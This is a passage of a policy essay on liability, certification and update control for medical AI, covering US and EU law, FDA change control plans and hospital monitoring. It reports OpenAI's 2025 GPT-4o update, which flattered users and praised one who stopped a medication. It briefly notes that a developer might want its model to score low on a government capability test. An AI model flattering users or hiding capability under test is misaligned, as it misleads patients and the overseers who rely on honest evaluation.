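Nearly all AI devices came through the 510(k) route, so most of their makers cannot use the defence that succeeded in *Riegel*. Neither decision dealt with the few devices that came through the De Novo route. The man's haemorrhage program was a 510(k) device, so his claim survives this stage.

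He then has to show what was wrong with the program, not just that it missed his bleed. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, explain that courts have hesitated to apply product liability law to software because it is not a tangible object. Most states also require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable, safer design was available and that the injury was foreseeable. Identifying the defect is difficult in a neural network, because even the developer may not know why it missed a bleed on a particular scan.

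Poor screen design can be easier to prove. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the plaintiffs argued that a drug-management program's interface had led doctors to believe they had scheduled a medicine when they hadn't, and the court upheld their claim.

The man could also argue that the developer failed to warn, for instance, that the program often misses small bleeds. Under the learned intermediary rule, which most states apply to prescription drugs and many medical devices, a manufacturer normally meets its duty by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The doctor is expected to understand the warning and apply it to the patient's case. Hashimoto and colleagues say that developers of surgical AI must tell users if a tool is unvalidated for certain patients, and may be liable if they don't. If this developer did warn the hospital's radiologists about small bleeds, the man's complaint is against the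 radiologists instead.

That rule makes sense only if a doctor can act on the warning. It fits badly when the AI gives a diagnosis directly to a patient, because there is no intermediary. It also fits badly when a radiologist has a minute to read a scan. A radiologist also learns very little about which scans to distrust from a general statement that clinicians must use their own judgement.

### Claims against the hospital and the radiologist

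The hospital may be liable for its own negligence. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, this could include buying a tool without vetting it, failing to install updates, or keeping a tool that performs badly. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, which Mello and Guha reviewed, the plaintiffs alleged that the hospital had harmed patients by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. A hospital is also usually liable for its employees' negligence, although many radiologists work for independent groups.

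The man's lawyer would ask for the hospital's tests of the haemorrhage program. If the tests showed that the program missed many small bleeds and the hospital kept using it anyway, the claim would be strong. This can give a cautious executive a bad reason not to test at all. Courts can remove that reason by treating the failure to test as negligence. Published standards from accreditors and specialty societies make it easier for courts to do so.

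To succeed against the radiologist, the man must show that a reasonably competent radiologist would have found the bleed in similar circumstances. Relying on the AI is seldom a complete defence. Hashimoto and colleagues report that courts have held doctors liable for following faulty software or guidelines, because doctors must verify critical information themselves. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* describes a 2018 Japanese health ministry notice that treats AI as a tool and leaves final responsibility for the diagnosis with the physician. The article questions whether this is still adequate now that AI has more influence on clinical decisions.

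The standard of care may also change as AI improves. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, suggest that a doctor could be negligent for adopting a poorly validated tool too early, or for unreasonably refusing one that guidelines have come to recommend. This is sensible in principle, but a doctor can't always tell how far a tool has progressed from poorly validated to recommended.

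A program may also work well for most patients and badly for a few. Mello and Guha point out that this makes it hard to prove that a doctor should have distrusted the output for a particular patient. That difficulty can protect the doctor and leave the patient without compensation.

### What the contract changes

The developer and the hospital will have signed a contract, which may contain disclaimers and indemnities (promises by one side to cover the other's losses). The patient has not signed it, so one might expect it to affect only how the developer and the hospital divide the cost of compensation.

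In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a 2023 case that Mello and Guha describe, a contract helped determine who could be held liable. Screening software classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because its licence agreement, which the patient had probably never seen, gave physicians the final decision. The developer was also not a "healthcare provider" under state law. The physicians remained as defendants, and the claim that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves could go to trial.

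Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate who pays for harm, because many AI developers are competing for their business. The contract could make the developer pay for errors in the model's output and the hospital pay for poor deployment or misuse. It could also require the developer to carry enough insurance to cover its share.

This division is fair in simple cases, but the parties may disagree about which kind of error occurred. When researchers found that Epic's sepsis model missed most cases, Epic replied that the hospital needed to tune it first. By Epic's account, the error was in deployment, but a hospital could equally blame the model's output. A contract that specifies who sets the threshold, on what evidence and with what minimum sensitivity would reduce such disputes, but a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get those terms.

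### The European rules

Santangelo and colleagues report that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive counts software as a product, so the man's lawyer would not need to argue that point in Europe. Liability is also strict, so he would not have to prove that the developer was careless. He would still have to show that the program was defective, that he suffered harm and that the defect caused it.

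The directive makes these things easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The developer can try to rebut that presumption. These rules address the main obstacle that Mello and Guha found in American cases, where plaintiffs struggled to explain why software had failed.

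The directive doesn't cover doctors or hospitals, whose fault is still decided under national law. In Romania, for example, *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* explains that a doctor who relies only on an AI recommendation may be liable for malpractice. A hospital may be liable for negligence in choosing, introducing or supervising a system, and directly liable if it lets AI decide without a doctor. A European patient can therefore have an easier claim against the developer and an ordinary negligence claim against the doctor over the same missed bleed. If the program worked as well as anyone was entitled to expect, the patient may lose against the developer even under the new rules.

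### Where blame lands in practice

There are still few court decisions on this question. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. The medical cases mainly involved faults in software that manages care or resources, decisions that doctors made after consulting software, or malfunctions of software inside devices. Courts did not clearly distinguish AI from ordinary software, so a decision about a simple program could later affect claims about a neural network.

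The 51 decisions can't show how often each party pays. Few negligent injuries become claims, as NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* notes, and private settlements leave no judgment to study. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a 2026 legal commentary, finds that no clear framework has yet emerged for claims against AI developers.

Experiments with mock jurors provide some evidence about how people assign blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one published in NEJM AI. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and one who had missed a chest abnormality. The researchers varied what participants learned about the AI. The results for the brain bleed were as follows.

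| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |

Participants treated a correct AI result as strong evidence against a radiologist who missed the bleed. This is reasonable up to a point, because the radiologist had a second chance to find it. But an AI program that flags many healthy patients will also be right about some bleeds by luck, so jurors need to know how often it raises false alarms to judge whether the radiologist should have believed it. When the AI also missed the bleed, this protected the radiologist only slightly unless participants learned the AI's error rate.

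The radiologist's way of working also mattered. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up experiment with 282 participants, again used a hypothetical malpractice case. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reviewing the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice, even though the mistake was the same. Hospitals might respond by requiring two reviews of every scan, which would protect their radiologists in court but use up much of the time that AI was supposed to save. They should first find out whether the second review catches more disease.

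Other researchers have tested the fear that malpractice law will stop doctors from following unusual but beneficial AI advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) studied 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added Germany, where courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. In each version of the story, chemotherapy harmed a woman with ovarian cancer, and participants rated how reasonable her doctor's decision had been on a scale from 1 to 7.

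| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups judged a doctor who rejected an AI's standard advice more harshly than one who accepted it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting or rejecting it made no significant difference to their judgment. These results give little support to the fear that the law punishes doctors for following unusual AI advice. But giving the standard dose protected doctors less if the AI had recommended something else. Among the US public, the rating for doctors who gave the standard dose fell from 5.45 to 5.03 when they had overruled the AI.

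These differences are all under one point, and the researchers excluded over 40% of participants under preset rules. The mock jurors also read a short story alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together. More importantly for the moral crumple zone, both groups of researchers asked about the doctor. Participants might have blamed the doctor less if they could have divided the damages among the doctor, the hospital and the developer.

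### Should liability follow control?

The argument that each party should pay for the failures it controls is attractive because liability gives people a reason to prevent harm, which works only if they can prevent it. The developer can correct a defect in the model, the hospital can change a bad threshold, and the clinician can reject an implausible result. Making a clinician pay for a defect in the model would be unfair and would do nothing to improve the model.

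The argument is harder to apply when several parties could each have prevented the injury. Suppose the haemorrhage program does badly on images from older scanners. The developer knew this but mentioned it only in a technical appendix, the hospital had an older scanner but didn't test the program on it, and the radiologist was reading twice the usual number of scans. A clear warning, a local test or a slower reading might each have saved the patient. All three parties had some control, and no formula determines whether the developer's share should be 30% or 60%.

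A court would do better to ask what each party knew or should have known, what it had the authority to change, and how much prevention would have cost. By this test, the radiologist had less control than it seems. Santangelo and colleagues write that a nominal power to override AI is not enough if staffing, time pressure or the interface makes critical review unrealistic. The hospital set the workload, so it shares responsibility for a hurried reading. The test also makes it harder for a developer to escape liability by adding a human approval step that nobody has time to perform properly.

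Dividing responsibility accurately takes time, and the patient may need care immediately. In some states, a patient can collect the whole award from one liable defendant, which must then pursue the others for their shares. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient may lose the part owed by a small AI company that has gone bankrupt.

A rival view is that liability should rest on the party best able to insure against the harm. Suppose a program is used 2 million times a year and contributes to 20 serious injuries, each costing $1 million. The total is $20 million, or $10 per use. A developer or a large hospital group can add this to its prices, but one injury could ruin an uninsured doctor. The patient would also receive compensation without a long argument about who controlled what. Matthias notes that society already uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of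 accidents that are nobody's fault.

The weakness of this view is that a fully insured company may take less care. Insurers can counter that by charging more for dangerous products or requiring local tests, but they have few AI claims to estimate the risk from. AI errors may also be harder to insure than doctors' errors, because one defect can produce claims from every hospital that uses the program.

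The two views are easier to reconcile if compensation and prevention are treated as separate questions. The patient could first recover compensation from the hospital or the developer, since both can insure. The hospital and developer could then divide the cost according to how much control each had, using test results and logs that a patient would find hard to obtain. The doctor would still answer to the employer or licensing board for reckless conduct. This arrangement would raise premiums, and a court would still need to decide whether the AI error caused the injury.

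### Certificates as evidence and as excuses

A certificate can clarify who was supposed to do what, but its holder can also use it to avoid questions about responsibility. This risk varies with the kind of assurance.

Premarket approval gives a product's manufacturer the strongest defense, because it can end a lawsuit before a court examines the design. This is easier to justify for a catheter, whose approved design stays the same in every hospital, than for an AI program whose accuracy depends on local scanners and patients. A 510(k) clearance doesn't block lawsuits this way, but a precise statement of intended use on the label still helps the hospital and the doctor recognize when they are taking a risk of their own.

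An accreditation certificate can help a hospital argue that it was careful. It should count for little in the man's case if the accreditor looked only at policies and never asked how often the haemorrhage program missed a bleed. Accreditation clarifies responsibility much more when it makes the hospital name a person who monitors each tool and can switch it off, as the American College of Radiology's practice standard encourages. Thompson similarly recommends that large organisations give specific overseers a duty to find and correct faulty structures. With either arrangement, investigators know whom to ask if nobody corrects a known fault. The overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation well, and Thompson admits that these requirements can conflict.

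Hashimoto and colleagues expect a credential for a particular AI tool to provide a defensible benchmark of competence and reduce liability. The credential would help a surgeon who had trained properly and made a reasonable decision. But a hospital could also use it to argue that the surgeon had been taught when to overrule the software, even if the surgeon had no time to do so. To prevent this, the credential should state the conditions under which its holder can supervise the tool safely, including the maximum workload. A hospital that exceeded that workload could then no longer treat the surgeon's signature as proof of adequate supervision.

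A licence for the AI system itself would need to name a company that answers for the system's decisions, as Bressman and colleagues propose for its more autonomous functions. The software cannot pay damages, so if the licence named only the software, an injured patient would still not know whom to sue.

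## What an update does to each kind of certificate

A certificate records what an examiner found on a particular date, but AI products can change far more often than scanners or surgeons do. A licence could correctly name the company responsible for an AI system and still describe software that the company replaced last month. The system's performance can also change even if nobody updates the software.

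### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example | Who can know first |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains the model | A haemorrhage program learns from 50,000 new scans | The manufacturer |
| The supplier of the foundation model alters it | A health chatbot starts giving more reassuring answers | The supplier |
| The product adapts to a site | A sepsis model retrains on one hospital's records | The manufacturer and that hospital |
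| The world changes while the model stays fixed | A new virus alters the mix of patients | The hospital, if it monitors results |

In a 2019 article in *Science*, Babic and colleagues asked whether a regulator should authorise only the version it has reviewed or let an algorithm go on learning after sale. If the regulator freezes the model, the certificate stays true of the software, but patients lose any improvement from new data. If the model keeps learning, the regulator has never examined the version in use. Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to focus on continuously monitoring the risks.

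Freezing a model also doesn't guarantee that it will keep performing as it did when it was certified. Alerts from Epic's sepsis model jumped at the start of the pandemic because the hospitals' patients had changed, but a certificate for a frozen model would have stayed in force.

The dilemma matters more for products that change often. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* describes revalidating each major update as a minor problem for models that developers retrain occasionally, but a major one for models that learn in or near real time.

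### Authorising changes in advance

US manufacturers normally need a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a product's safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies, and the FDA authorises them together with the product, so those changes don't need new submissions. Covington dates the first such plans to 2020, and Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them in December 2022.

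The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025 with the same three parts. Suppose a manufacturer expects to adapt its haemorrhage program to a new brand of scanner:

1. The manufacturer writes the plan before the program goes on sale. The first part describes the change. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing it, with a pass mark fixed in advance, such as 90% sensitivity on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. The third weighs the benefits and risks.
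2. The FDA reviews the plan and the program together. If the manufacturer can't resolve the agency's objections to the plan, it can withdraw the plan and still get the program authorised.
3. Once the manufacturer has enough scans from the new scanner, it retrains the model and runs the agreed tests.
4. If the new version passes, the manufacturer releases it without another submission, records the change and informs users in the way the plan specifies.
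5. If the new version fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Releasing it anyway would probably require a new submission, and without one the FDA could seize the product or seek an injunction.

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The changes must stay within the product's intended use. A plan could therefore cover retraining on more data or improving results for a group of patients the product already serves, but not turning a program that flags urgent scans into one that diagnoses strokes.

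The FDA will also consider plans for automatic updates and for changes that differ between hospitals. For local changes, the manufacturer must explain which local conditions justify them. Here the FDA is in effect approving a procedure for producing new versions, and its reviewers may never see the version a particular hospital uses. If the manufacturer later applies for a different change, the agency wants a summary of the updates made under the plan but does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. The plan's value therefore depends on its tests, which the manufacturer wrote before it knew how the product would behave in use.

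### How many products have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counted how many of the AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. They found 43 of 794, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. In public documents, 72% of the plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

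Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. The number may be low partly because many manufacturers rarely make changes large enough to need a plan. Others may find it hard to set a pass mark for a model they have not yet trained.

Such plans are becoming more common in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which searched up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. The records are not always reliable. The FDA's database and the public summaries disagreed for 9 of the 34 devices, and the researchers had to resolve the differences.

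None of the public summaries for those 34 devices mentioned continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift at which the manufacturer would retrain the model. The confidential plans may contain both, but a hospital that reads only the public summary can't tell whether anyone will notice when the product gets worse.

### The European test of "substantial modification"

The EU's AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect, makes a similar distinction. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider set out in advance do not count.

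Under the European test, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. This makes sense for a hospital that rebuilds a model, but it could deter hospitals from retraining a model on their own patients' data, which Epic now recommends for its sepsis model. The provider can reduce this risk by including local training in its original assessment.

The test is also hard to apply to changes the provider did not make. If a supplier alters the foundation model inside a medical product, the provider has to test the product to find out whether it still complies, and it will do that only if it knows about the change.

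### Changes by the foundation model's supplier

The FDA raised this problem in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the same paper that considers competency tests for AI products. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, summarizes the options. Some changes might only need a record in the manufacturer's own quality system, while others might need the FDA's permission first. The FDA also asks how a manufacturer should detect a supplier's change and judge its effect on the product.

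Covington reports that the FDA mentions contracts and technical controls as ways to do this. A contract could require the supplier to give 60 days' notice and keep the old version running in the meantime. A small manufacturer may not get those terms from a large AI company. Even if it does, the contract mainly gives the manufacturer time for testing, because suppliers eventually retire old versions.

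A technical control could catch a change that the supplier did not announce. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers through FDA review, proposed in 2024 that they run the same performance test on their product every night. If a chatbot sent 98% of simulated emergencies to hospital on Monday and 91% on Tuesday, the manufacturer would know that something had changed. The method is cheap because software can run the test and mark most of the answers. It will miss any change in behaviour that the test questions don't cover.

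The FDA also asks whether suppliers should give it confidential information about their models. Manufacturers of drug and device components already do this through "master files", which customers can cite in their own applications without seeing the trade secrets in them. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that a foundation model can determine which requests a product refuses and how it presents its answers, while the product's manufacturer has limited access to information about the model.

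According to Innolitics, the FDA would like a file to include the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare, test results for different groups of patients and a commitment to announce updates. Filing would be voluntary, and a file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

The commitment to announce updates is probably the most useful item, because the rest of the file goes out of date when the model changes. But suppliers have little reason to file. The FDA itself asks what would make the files worthwhile given the "limited incentive to disclose". A supplier that sells mostly to other industries may not want the obligations. The FDA could encourage suppliers to file by asking manufacturers for more testing when their supplier has not, since manufacturers would then prefer suppliers that had filed.

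The file is also confidential, so the FDA would learn about an update from it, but the hospital using the product would not. MedTech Dive quotes the lawyer Kayla Cristales, who expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to provide updates. If so, requiring the manufacturer to pass the relevant part on to hospitals would help.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

An update can pass the developer's tests and still go wrong, as an example from outside medicine shows. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The BBC reported that ChatGPT had praised one user who told it about stopping a medication.

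OpenAI explained what happened in a May 2, 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had combined several changes that each looked useful alone. One was a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened another signal that had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model, and gave the new version to a small share of users so it could compare their responses with everyone else's. The automated tests looked good and these users seemed to like the model, but some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, so the experts' impressions were the only evidence it had against the good scores, and it went ahead. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

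Suppose a company had built a mental health product that always used the latest version of this model. A patient who wanted to stop treatment could have got a different answer on Saturday than on Thursday, even though the product's interface, instructions and label, the clinic's accreditation and the therapists' licences would all have stayed the same. The manufacturer could have avoided the problem by using a fixed, dated version of the model, or found it with a nightly test that included cases in which patients ask for approval of a bad decision.

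A change control plan would have helped only if its tests covered flattery. The update would have passed under a plan that used patients' satisfaction as its pass mark, because people often like being agreed with. Human testers noticed a problem that the scores did not show, so a plan should specify what happens when testers are uneasy but the scores are good. OpenAI later said it would treat such concerns about behaviour as a reason to block a release.

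Users discovered the fault within days because flattery is easy to see and so many people were using ChatGPT. An update that made a medical program miss 3% more strokes would be much harder to notice, since each doctor would see few of the extra misses and might not recognise them. The speed of the GPT-4o withdrawal is therefore a poor guide to how quickly hospitals would catch a bad update.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

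In its paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative product before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This may be the paper's most important question. The FDA suggests that the manufacturer could repeat the original tests at intervals, independent clinicians could review a sample of real conversations or outputs, and software could check for drift. It also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervising.

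Innolitics strongly supports the exchange, arguing that a study before sale measures one version on one group of patients, months before launch, when the company has no income from the product. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. The argument is reasonable, although Innolitics' customers would save money if the FDA accepted it.

The danger is that patients bear the extra uncertainty while the evidence comes in. Suppose the FDA accepts a product after 900 test cases with no serious error, where it would once have asked for 9,000. With 9,000 clean cases, one can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1 in 3,000. With 900, one can be equally confident only that it is below 1 in 300. If 100,000 patients use the product before the first monitoring results arrive, up to about 330 could be seriously harmed, instead of 33. If the FDA limited the product to 3,000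 patients at first, the figure would be about 10. Such a limit, along with the kind of lapsing clearance that Lee and colleagues suggest, would make the exchange much easier to defend.

It is unclear whether the FDA would go through with the exchange. Lenz points out that earlier guidance already allowed data collected after sale to settle some questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option. Lenz also thinks some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Without the power to enforce monitoring, the FDA would be trading evidence it can demand today for evidence it might not get.

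### How hospitals, industry and patients responded

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, healthcare providers and device companies among those who replied.

Provider groups have lobbied for technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their products, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, which represents telehealth organisations, also asked for manufacturer accountability. It supports change control plans and joint federal and state trial schemes (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

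The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) accepts that monitoring and evidence should increase with risk, but warns against sharp category lines, where a small difference in how a company describes a product leads to a much heavier burden. Updates make this warning more relevant because a chatbot that gives information could become slightly more directive with each version, and sharp lines would give the manufacturer a reason to describe every step as too small to matter.

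The disagreement over monitoring was already clear in a 2025 FDA consultation on how AI devices perform in actual use. MedTech Dive reports that patients asked for stronger reporting after sale, medical groups said manufacturers should do that reporting, and device companies opposed new requirements. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes the companies' view that the FDA's quality system rules are sufficient. The American Hospital Association argued that gaps remain in monitoring, and 24x7 quotes its observation that AI tools are designed to be "continually updating".

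Lenz identifies a weakness in the companies' position. Under the quality system rules, a design change triggers new checks after release, but a product can drift even if its design stays the same. The existing rules therefore work best for updates that the manufacturer makes itself.

The hospitals are right that they can't be expected to discover a supplier's update on their own. But a manufacturer can't monitor accuracy without knowing what happened to the patients, and hospitals hold those records. If hospitals want manufacturers to do the monitoring, they will have to share patient outcomes with them or with a registry that both sides trust.

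### The hospital's re-testing workload

Even with a responsible manufacturer, a hospital has a good reason to test each new version locally, because an update that helps most hospitals may do harm at one with unusual scanners or patients. The difficulty is the amount of work. Suppose a hospital has 40 AI tools, each with a monthly update, and tests every update on 500 cases for which experts have established the right answer:

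40 tools × 12 updates × 500 cases = 240,000 cases a year

Labelling 240,000 cases at five minutes each would take 20,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 11 people. Many current tools change less often than this, but products built on foundation models could easily change more often.

Even after all that work, the hospital could miss a moderate decline in sensitivity. If 50 of the 500 cases are haemorrhages and the program finds 45 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. The hospital will also investigate about 24 false alarms a year if each of the 480 tests has a 5% chance of wrongly signalling a problem.

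The simplest saving is for the hospital to label 20,000 cases once and run each new version on them automatically. The set will slowly go out of date as scanners and patients change, so the hospital should replace part of it every year. It should also withhold the cases from the vendor, who might otherwise tune the product to them.

A bigger saving comes from running the old and new versions on recent cases and asking an expert to review only those where they disagree. If they disagree on 3% of 500 cases, the expert reviews 15 cases per update, or 7,200 a year for all 40 tools. This comparison is good at showing whether an update made the tool better or worse, but it can't reveal mistakes that both versions make. It is also harder to use with software that writes text, because two versions will rarely word an answer identically. The vendor also has to keep the old version available. Hospitals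 should require this in the contract, so that they can also return to the old version if the new one is worse.

The hospital could also match the amount of testing to each tool's risk. If five dangerous tools get the full monthly test and the other 35 get 100 cases every three months, the annual total falls from 240,000 to 44,000 cases.

An accreditor can't check each version either, because the same hospital would receive 1,440 updates between two visits three years apart. A surveyor can pick a few updates from the log and ask who knew about each one, what test the hospital ran and what it did with the result. An accreditation certificate can stay valid through updates better than a product certificate can, because it describes how the hospital handles change. But it gives little assurance if the hospital can't show that it tested the updates the surveyor picks.

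### When a tool that works seems to be failing

Monitoring results can also be wrong for a tool that predicts events, because staff who act on its warnings prevent some of those events. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra care. The tool flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. If staff see the warnings, they treat the flagged patients early and prevent 60 of the 80 deteriorations.

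| | Warnings hidden from staff | Staff act on the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 40 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Deteriorations that the tool flagged | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

The tool has prevented more than half of the deteriorations, yet both of its accuracy figures have fallen sharply. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might switch it off. Worse, a manufacturer might retrain the model on these records, in which most patients with the warning signs did well. The new version could then treat the signs as harmless and stop flagging the patients who need help most.

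The effect is much weaker for tools that detect something already present. Treating a haemorrhage early does not remove it from the scan, so a later reviewer can still see that the program was right.

For predictive tools, a silent trial before use gives the figures in the first column, but it can't show what happens years later. Hiding the warnings for a random sample of patients would be the most reliable way to keep measuring accuracy, but that is hard to justify when the warning concerns something like sepsis. A hospital could instead record what staff did after each warning and compare its total number of deteriorations with the number on similar wards without the tool. This is less precise because the wards may differ in other ways, but it measures what matters to patients. For an update, the hospital can run the new version silently beside the old one, so patients keep the protection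 they already had.

### Clinicians who learned an earlier version

US physicians who read mammograms, and robotic surgeons at Deaconess Hospital, must show every two years that they have handled enough recent cases. An AI tool updated monthly could change 24 times between those checks.

An update to an AI tool has little effect on a general licence, because the licence certifies knowledge of medicine that changes slowly. A credential for one AI tool, which Hashimoto and colleagues suggest for surgeons, is more likely to become outdated. It mainly covers the tool's known failures, and an update may remove some of those and introduce others.

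An update can improve the product and still make patients less safe. Imagine a program that misses 100 of 1,000 haemorrhages, nearly all of them small. Radiologists have learned to look for small bleeds and find 80 of the 100, so 20 patients go undiagnosed. A new version misses only 60, but these bleeds are a few days old and can look much like normal brain. The radiologists aren't expecting this and find only 20 of them. The program now misses 40% fewer haemorrhages, but the number of undiagnosed patients has doubled to 40.

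Clinicians can adjust only if they know what changed. In the study by Dabek and colleagues, 70% of the devices with a plan for notifying users relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, alone or with other methods. Only 33% used a notice in the software, and 30% contacted users directly. Few radiologists will reread the instructions for a program they use every day, so a notice on the screen is more likely to reach them.

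Testing every clinician after every update would be impractical, and most updates would not justify it. The mammography rule is a better example to follow. It requires physicians to get extra training before they read images from a new type of mammography, rather than at their next renewal. For an AI update, ten minutes of training might be enough, ideally on cases where the old and new versions disagreed. If the new version makes a dangerous new kind of mistake, the hospital could require clinicians to work through those cases before they use it.

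## How far medicine's division of labour fits general-purpose AI

A hospital can require its radiologists to learn what changed in a new version of a program, because it employs them and knows what they use the program for. A company that offers a chatbot to the public has no such control over its users. One user may ask the chatbot to write code while another asks about chest pain, and nobody has trained either of them. Even so, governments and companies have begun to check general-purpose AI in ways that resemble the three checks in medicine. They test some models before release, set rules for organisations and vet some users.

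### Testing the model before release

The nearest US counterpart to FDA review is an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs federal agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", which use them early to strengthen their own security. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

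The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that public release does not depend on government approval. A developer could therefore release a model despite the reviewers' concerns.

A manufacturer wants its haemorrhage program to score well on the FDA's test, because the score measures how reliably the program does its job. A high score on the government's test means that the model could be dangerous, so a developer that wants to avoid the process would welcome a low one. The testers therefore have to make sure they have seen the model's full ability.

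Outsiders can't easily judge the scheme. The government finalised the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished on September 10. A coalition letter released by the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked the president to publish it. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could train on them, but that doesn't justify hiding the procedure. The Commerce Department's AI safety centre may also lack the independence it is supposed to have. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its own offices.

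In the interview with Penn LDI, Bergman, who proposed a licence for clinical AI in one setting, makes the more basic objection that the government reviews the model, whereas the risk to patients arises in deployment. The Epic Sepsis Model's record supports this objection, because the same software performed differently at different hospitals and thresholds. Bergman also sees the order mainly as a national security measure, with unclear effects on medicine.

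The objection is weaker for cyberattacks. An attacker needs only a capable model and a way around its safeguards, while a patient's safety also depends on a well-run hospital and a suitable threshold. Testing the model is therefore a much better way to measure its usefulness to an attacker than its safety for a patient. The executive order is a reasonable place to start on cyberattacks, but a model that passed the government's test could still give terrible medical advice.

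### Developers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act separates the "provider", which develops a system and markets it under its own name, from the "deployer", which uses the system in its work. The Act's most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that help decide who gets a job or a loan. For a program that ranks job applicants, the provider's duties are set out from Article 16 onward, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, and the European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of the employer that buys it.

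| | Provider of the program | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess the program against the Act's requirements and write instructions | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it |
| Data | Train and test on suitable data | Make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
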